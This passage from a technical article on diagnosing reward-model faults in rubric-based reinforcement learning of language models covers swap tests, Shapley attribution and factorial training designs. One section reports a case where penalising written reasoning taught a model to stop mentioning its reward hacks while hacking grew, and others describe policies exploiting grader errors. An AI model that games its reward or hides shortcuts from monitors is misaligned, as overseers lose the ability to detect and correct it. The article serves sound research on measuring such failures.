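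With a rubric, a good way to run the control is to shuffle the scores among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the advantages the same size but removes their connection to quality. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a run that rewards only format, a second model family and a benchmark newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so these precautions also apply to much of the evidence on graders and rubrics.

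### A penalty on the wrong text

Sometimes every component works and the program connects them wrongly. For example, a penalty for taking shortcuts may be meant for the final answer but also reach the model's written reasoning. Google estimated the effect of training on written reasoning from an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

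| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that suggest reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who tracked the terms alone would have seen hacking decline steeply while it was in fact growing.

The 61% is easy to misread because it measures terms, not hacks. Of every 100 hacks at the start, 89 were openly mentioned and 11 were silent. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as their typical features, there would be 126 at the end, 80 open and 46 silent. Open hacks would have fallen by only about a tenth, while silent ones would have quadrupled.

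In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, but not that the pressure caused the extra hacking, which might have grown anyway.

A better rubric would not have caught this fault, because the designers did want to discourage shortcuts. A better grader would not have caught it either, because a grader that reads "I could just hard-code the expected output" and reports a shortcut has judged that text correctly. A panel of stronger models given the same text would agree, so re-grading would find no error. A more accurate grader might make things worse by catching more of the admissions and penalising them more consistently. In the three-part equation this is a processing error, because the correct verdict is the one on the text that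 the designers meant the penalty to cover.

A developer can easily find the fault by editing stored responses and running them through the whole reward program. The developer first edits only the reasoning, adding a sentence about a shortcut. If the penalty is meant to cover only the final answer, the reward should not change. The developer then restores the original reasoning and puts a real shortcut into the answer, which should lower the reward.

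## Running the tests together and dividing up the gap

The results of several swap tests often don't add up to the whole gap between reward and quality, because the components affect one another. Before dividing the gap, a developer has to put all the results on one scale.

### A common scale

Points from different judges are not directly comparable. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, three judges scored the same medical answers. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8.2 with a model from the training grader's family. Subtracting one judge's gain from another's would partly measure the difference in how widely the two judges spread their scores.

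Counting wins avoids most of this problem. For each prompt, the developer records whether a given scoring method ranks the trained model's response above the untrained model's. The gain is the share of prompts that the trained model wins, minus one half, so a gain of +0.20 means it wins on 70% of prompts. The same count works for rubric scores and for doctors who choose between the two responses without a rubric.

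Ties should count as half a win. GPT-5.6-luna compared 300 pairs of science answers in both orders. It chose the untrained model's answer in 151 pairs and the trained model's in 15. In the other 134, the result was a tie or changed with the order. The untrained model wins about 90% of the time if those pairs are dropped, but 73% if each counts as half a win. Win counts also don't reflect margins, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

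Another option is to fix the ends of the scale. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges graded a blank answer sheet and a reference sheet along with the real ones. The blank sheet got zero in all 432 gradings, and the reference sheet averaged 0.990 of full marks. This confirms that the judges agree about the extremes, but a 0.6 from one judge could still mean something different from a 0.6 from another.

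The evaluation settings have to match too. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues trained one model with five different judges and scored the results under two length limits. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.208 on HealthBench, below the untrained model's 0.266, because 97% of its answers reached the limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and more prompts, it scored at least 0.296, against 0.257 for the untrained model. A developer could conclude that this judge had harmed or helped the policy, depending on the length limit.

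### A worked attribution

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has trained a policy with a cheap grader and a weighted sum, and has stored the trained and untrained models' responses to the same prompts. The developer scores these responses in five ways and converts each result into a gain in wins:

| How the developer scores the stored responses | Gain |
|---|---|
| Training grader, weighted sum (the proxy reward) | +0.20 |
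| Reference grader, weighted sum | +0.12 |
| Training grader, better aggregation | +0.09 |
| Reference grader, better aggregation | +0.04 |
| Quality judged without the rubric | −0.05 |

The gap to explain is 0.20 − (−0.05) = 0.25. The developer can start from the proxy reward and replace one component at a time, giving each component the drop that follows its replacement:

| Order of replacement | Grader | Aggregation | Remainder | Total |
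|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader, then aggregation | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Aggregation, then grader | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Banks have the same difficulty when they explain why this year's forecast of credit losses differs from last year's. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes the usual practice, which analysts call a walk. They swap in one new input, rerun the forecast, record the change and go on to the next input. The changes sum to the total difference in any order, but each input's share can depend heavily on when it is swapped in.

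In the example, the better grader removes 0.08 of the gap under the weighted sum but only 0.05 under the better aggregation. The difference is the interaction:

$$(0.20 - 0.12) - (0.09 - 0.04) = 0.03$$

Such an interaction could arise if the cheap grader gave false credit mainly on easy criteria. The better aggregation gives little credit for easy criteria when a response misses the vital one, so fixing either the grader or the aggregation removes some of the same undeserved wins. The shared 0.03 is attributed to whichever is fixed first.

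In the extreme case, the order alone determines the attribution. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example with two features of an investment strategy, in which whichever feature is added first gets credit for the full performance and the other gets none.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all the orders. If $C_i^{\pi}$ is the share of component $i$ under order $\pi$, and there are $k$ components, its Shapley share is

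$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\pi} C_i^{\pi}$$

With two components there are only two orders:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi_{\text{grader}} &= (0.08 + 0.05)/2 = 0.065\\
\phi_{\text{aggregation}} &= (0.11 + 0.08)/2 = 0.095
\end{aligned}
$$

Together they add up to 0.16, and the remainder is still 0.09. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) sets out the axioms that only this rule satisfies. The shares must add up to the total, components that always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a component that never changes anything must get zero. The last axiom is that a component's share for the sum of two outcomes must equal the sum of its shares for each.

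These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but no repair here lowers the measured gap by exactly 0.065. Replacing the grader lowers it by 0.08 if done alone and by 0.05 if done after fixing the aggregation. A developer deciding what to repair next needs those two figures. The average is more useful as a summary, and it should be reported with the interaction, since two components that don't overlap at all could also give 0.065 and 0.095. The three-part identity in effect replaces the aggregation first, so it would give 0.11 for the aggregation and 0.05 for the grader.

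The calculation needs a score for every combination of old and new components, which means $2^k$ scores for $k$ components (four for two, eight for three). This takes little compute when the verdicts are already stored. Mei and Lin add that every combination has to run and make sense. Implicit aggregation fails this condition because it leaves no separate verdicts to put into another formula. Mei and Lin advise merging inputs that depend on each other, which here would mean reporting a single share for grading and aggregation.

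### Why specification is the remainder

The developer in the example never measured specification error. The 0.09 is the part of the gap that remained after the developer replaced the grader and the aggregation. Judging quality without the rubric replaces the whole scoring procedure, so it can't be combined with the training grader's verdicts and has to be the last step.

The remainder therefore also contains every error in the references. Suppose the reference grader shares some of the training grader's mistakes, and a perfect grader would have given +0.02 under the better aggregation instead of +0.04. Then 0.02 of the remainder is due to the training grader's errors. Or suppose the quality judges dislike long answers more than doctors do, and doctors would have put the gain at +0.01 instead of −0.05. Using the doctors' figure would shrink the remainder from 0.09 to 0.03 and the whole gap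 from 0.25 to 0.19, with no change to the reward. Any flaw in the "better" aggregation also ends up in the remainder.

Real remainders can be much larger than this. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, the panel reversed its preference when it judged without the rubric, and the two results are at least 0.64 apart on the scale of wins. That gap includes the rubric's omissions, any fault in the aggregation, and the judges' own tastes.

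Measuring small shares also takes many prompts. Suppose that switching to the reference grader turns 12% of prompts from wins into losses and 4% from losses into wins, for a net drop of 0.08. With 300 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 0.044. The interaction is a difference between two such drops, and its margin of error is usually larger, so an interaction of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

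### Crediting bad behaviour and causing it

The worked example only re-scores stored responses, so it shows which component gives credit to the bad behaviour. To find out whether that component caused the behaviour, the developer has to change it and train again, because the stored responses come from a policy that learned from the old reward.

The two answers can differ widely. Zhang checked the untrained model's programs and flagged 77 of the 250 training problems as having tests that accept wrong solutions. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Yet retraining with the extra tests as the reward hardly changed held-out accuracy. Zhang concludes that such an audit measures exposure rather than final damage.

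On just the held-out problems with weak tests, Zhang found that the extra tests gave a larger benefit of 1.6 points. But five problems accounted for 60% of that benefit, and it did not clearly replicate in two other model families, so I would not base an attribution on it.

Re-scoring can also underestimate harm. Gupta and Joshi warn that audits of a fixed set of outputs may miss errors that a policy learns to trigger later, though they note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. For example, an audit of early responses would have found few false credits from the planted "python" fault.

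Mahmoud and colleagues' runs allow a rough causal estimate of the grader's effect. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one and retraining removed 58% of the fall in overall quality ratings in medicine and 81% in science. These shares apply to the original rubrics and the weighted sum, and could differ under another formula.

If a developer repairs the grader and retrains the policy but quality doesn't improve, the grader may have been harmless, or the new policy may have found another fault to exploit. The developer has to read the new responses to tell which happened, and ideally should also try repairing several components in combination.

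### Eight rewards, trained separately

A factorial experiment tests every combination of its factors. With two versions each of the rubric, the grader and the aggregation, there are eight rewards. The developer trains policies on each reward, using the same starting model, prompts and number of steps, and then scores all the policies with one outside measure of quality. The developer doesn't need to convert these scores into wins, because the same judges score every policy. A direct score may even be better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, the untrained model's win rate against the trained medical policies had a standard deviation of 13 points across three runs, while the judge's appropriateness scores for those policies had a standard deviation of 2.2.

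Here is an invented set of results, with quality out of 100. The last column divides the eight rewards into two halves.

| Rubric | Grader | Aggregation | Quality | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cheap | Weighted sum | 45 | A |
| Original | Cheap | Grouped | 53 | B |
| Original | Strong | Weighted sum | 53 | B |
| Original | Strong | Grouped | 53 | A |
| Revised | Cheap | Weighted sum | 45 | B |
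| Revised | Cheap | Grouped | 53 | A |
| Revised | Strong | Weighted sum | 53 | A |
| Revised | Strong | Grouped | 53 | B |

To find the effect of the grader, the developer subtracts the average of the four cheap-grader results (49) from the average of the four strong-grader results (53). This gives an effect of 4 points for the grader, and the same method gives 4 for the aggregation and 0 for the revised rubric. The developer should also look at the individual combinations, because the averages don't show that repairing either the grader or the aggregation alone gains 8 points and that repairing the other as well adds nothing.

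Shapley shares for these results are again 4, 4 and 0. A factorial average weights a component's effect equally across the four settings of the other two. The Shapley value gives the effect a weight of one third when neither of the other two has changed, one third when both have, and one sixth in each of the two settings where only one has. The two methods give the same shares unless there is a three-way interaction among the components.

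### How many runs

Two policies trained on the same reward will differ by chance, so each reward needs several runs with different random seeds. For two groups of $n$ runs, a standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs and a true difference $\Delta$, the usual requirement (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference) is

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs. At that level of variation, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per group, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found similar numbers for fine-tuning, with about 11 runs per group for an effect of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2, but it estimated the variation from only three runs.

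A factorial design needs fewer runs than testing the components one at a time, because every run counts in all three comparisons. To get 16 runs on each side of a comparison, it needs 32 runs, four for each of the eight rewards. Testing one component at a time would take 16 runs with the original reward and 16 with each of the three variants, or 64 in total, and could not reveal interactions.

The developer needs more runs to detect interactions, about 128 if one repair changes the effect of another by 5 points. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs occupied 16 H100 processors for about a day and a half. On the same hardware, 32 runs would take about 48 days and 128 would take about 192. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once because they lacked the computing power for more.

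These figures depend heavily on the outcome measure. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is closer to the variation in many of the appropriateness scores, 8 runs would be enough to detect an average effect of 5 points. Two runs per reward would still be wise, because without repeats the developer can't measure the noise.

### Running only half of the combinations

A fractional factorial design saves money by leaving out some combinations. Each half in the table contains two rewards with each version of each component, so the four rewards in either half give an estimate for all three components.

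But the estimates can be badly wrong. Revising the rubric actually has no effect, yet it seems to gain 4 points in half A, where the average rises from 49 to 53, and to lose 4 in half B. Within either half, the rubric's effect can't be separated from the interaction between grader and aggregation, which statisticians call aliasing. Training more policies on the same four rewards would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error.

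Aliasing does less harm when there are more components. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with five optional changes to their design and training, running 16 of the 32 combinations twice each. With that half of the combinations, the effect of each change is aliased only with the interaction among the other four, which is usually small. With half the combinations of three components, each effect is aliased with the interaction between the other two.

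Sengupta's results also show why changes should be tested in combination. One change, a gate on the model's attention layers, helped when added alone to the plain model but had almost no benefit on average across the tested combinations. Repeated runs also showed that an initial estimate of the noise, based on the spread of the effects in single runs, was about six times too high and had hidden several real effects.

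A reasonable compromise is to train on five of the eight versions of the reward: the original, each single repair, and all three repairs together. In the invented example, the single repairs gain 8, 8 and 0 points, but all three together gain only 8 instead of 16. The repairs therefore overlap, and the developer can run the missing pairs to find out where. Interactions in opposite directions could still cancel out and go unnoticed. A developer who has already run half A can complete the full design by adding half B.

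### The nearest existing experiment

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study that crosses rubric, grader and aggregation in training. The closest is a set of runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that crosses the aggregation with the added criterion about answering the question and staying in scope. These are appropriateness scores, averaged over three runs each:

| Aggregation | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
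|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The two changes together gain 18.1 points. Changing the criterion first gains 8.2 points, and then changing the aggregation gains another 9.9. In the reverse order, the aggregation gains 10.7 and the criterion 7.4. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley shares of 7.8 for the criterion and 10.3 for the aggregation. The interaction is 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the two gains seem nearly additive. The policy with both changes still falls 10 points short of the untrained model.

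This is the best available evidence that a rubric's omissions and its aggregation can both cause the same decline. The earlier cautions still apply, because the grader's task changed and the added criterion resembles the evaluation. The experiment used the same grader model throughout, so it cannot estimate the grader's share of the decline.

Other studies vary only one component. For example, *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* varies the judge, and the experiments by Lv and colleagues vary the formula. Their results can't be combined into one attribution because the studies used different rubrics and measures of quality, and neither shows how its component interacts with the others. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* crosses six judges with three versions of the rubric, but only to re-score existing answers.

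Studies that change two things at once are harder to use. *PAPO* (2026), which presents a method for training on rubrics and answer keys together, compares a three-level rubric paired with a 20-billion-parameter judge to a five-level rubric paired with a 120-billion-parameter judge, so any difference could come from the rubric or the judge. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based evaluation, reports a check that changed both the responses and the judge, and rightly calls it inconclusive.

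### From results to a likely source

Most developers will have only some of these results. The table gives the most likely source for each pattern and the main ways the pattern can mislead.

| Pattern of results | Likely source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The reference finds a much smaller gain under the same rubric and formula, and retraining with a better grader improves quality | Grader | The reference may be too strict on late responses, which inflates the grader's measured share |
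| The reference finds much false credit, but retraining with a better grader changes little | Grader errors that training does not exploit | There may be too few runs to detect the harm, or the new policy may be exploiting another fault |
| The grader and the reference both find a gain, but judges without the rubric prefer the untrained model | Rubric or aggregation | The grader and the reference may share a mistake, or the judges may dislike long answers more than users do |
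| A new formula applied to stored verdicts changes which responses win, and retraining on it improves quality | Aggregation | The formula may help by cancelling some of the grader's errors |
| Either of two repairs gains as much as both together | Overlap between two components | The quality measure may have reached its ceiling |
| Scores change when the same raw responses go through another parser or get a longer length limit | Extraction or truncation | The second parser may be the faulty one, and a longer limit may add new content as well as missing endings |
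| Shuffled scores produce nearly the same improvement as real ones | Starting model or training algorithm | The result may hold for only one model family or one benchmark |
| A large remainder survives every replacement | Rubric | The remainder includes errors by the reference grader and the quality judges, and flaws in the replacement formula |
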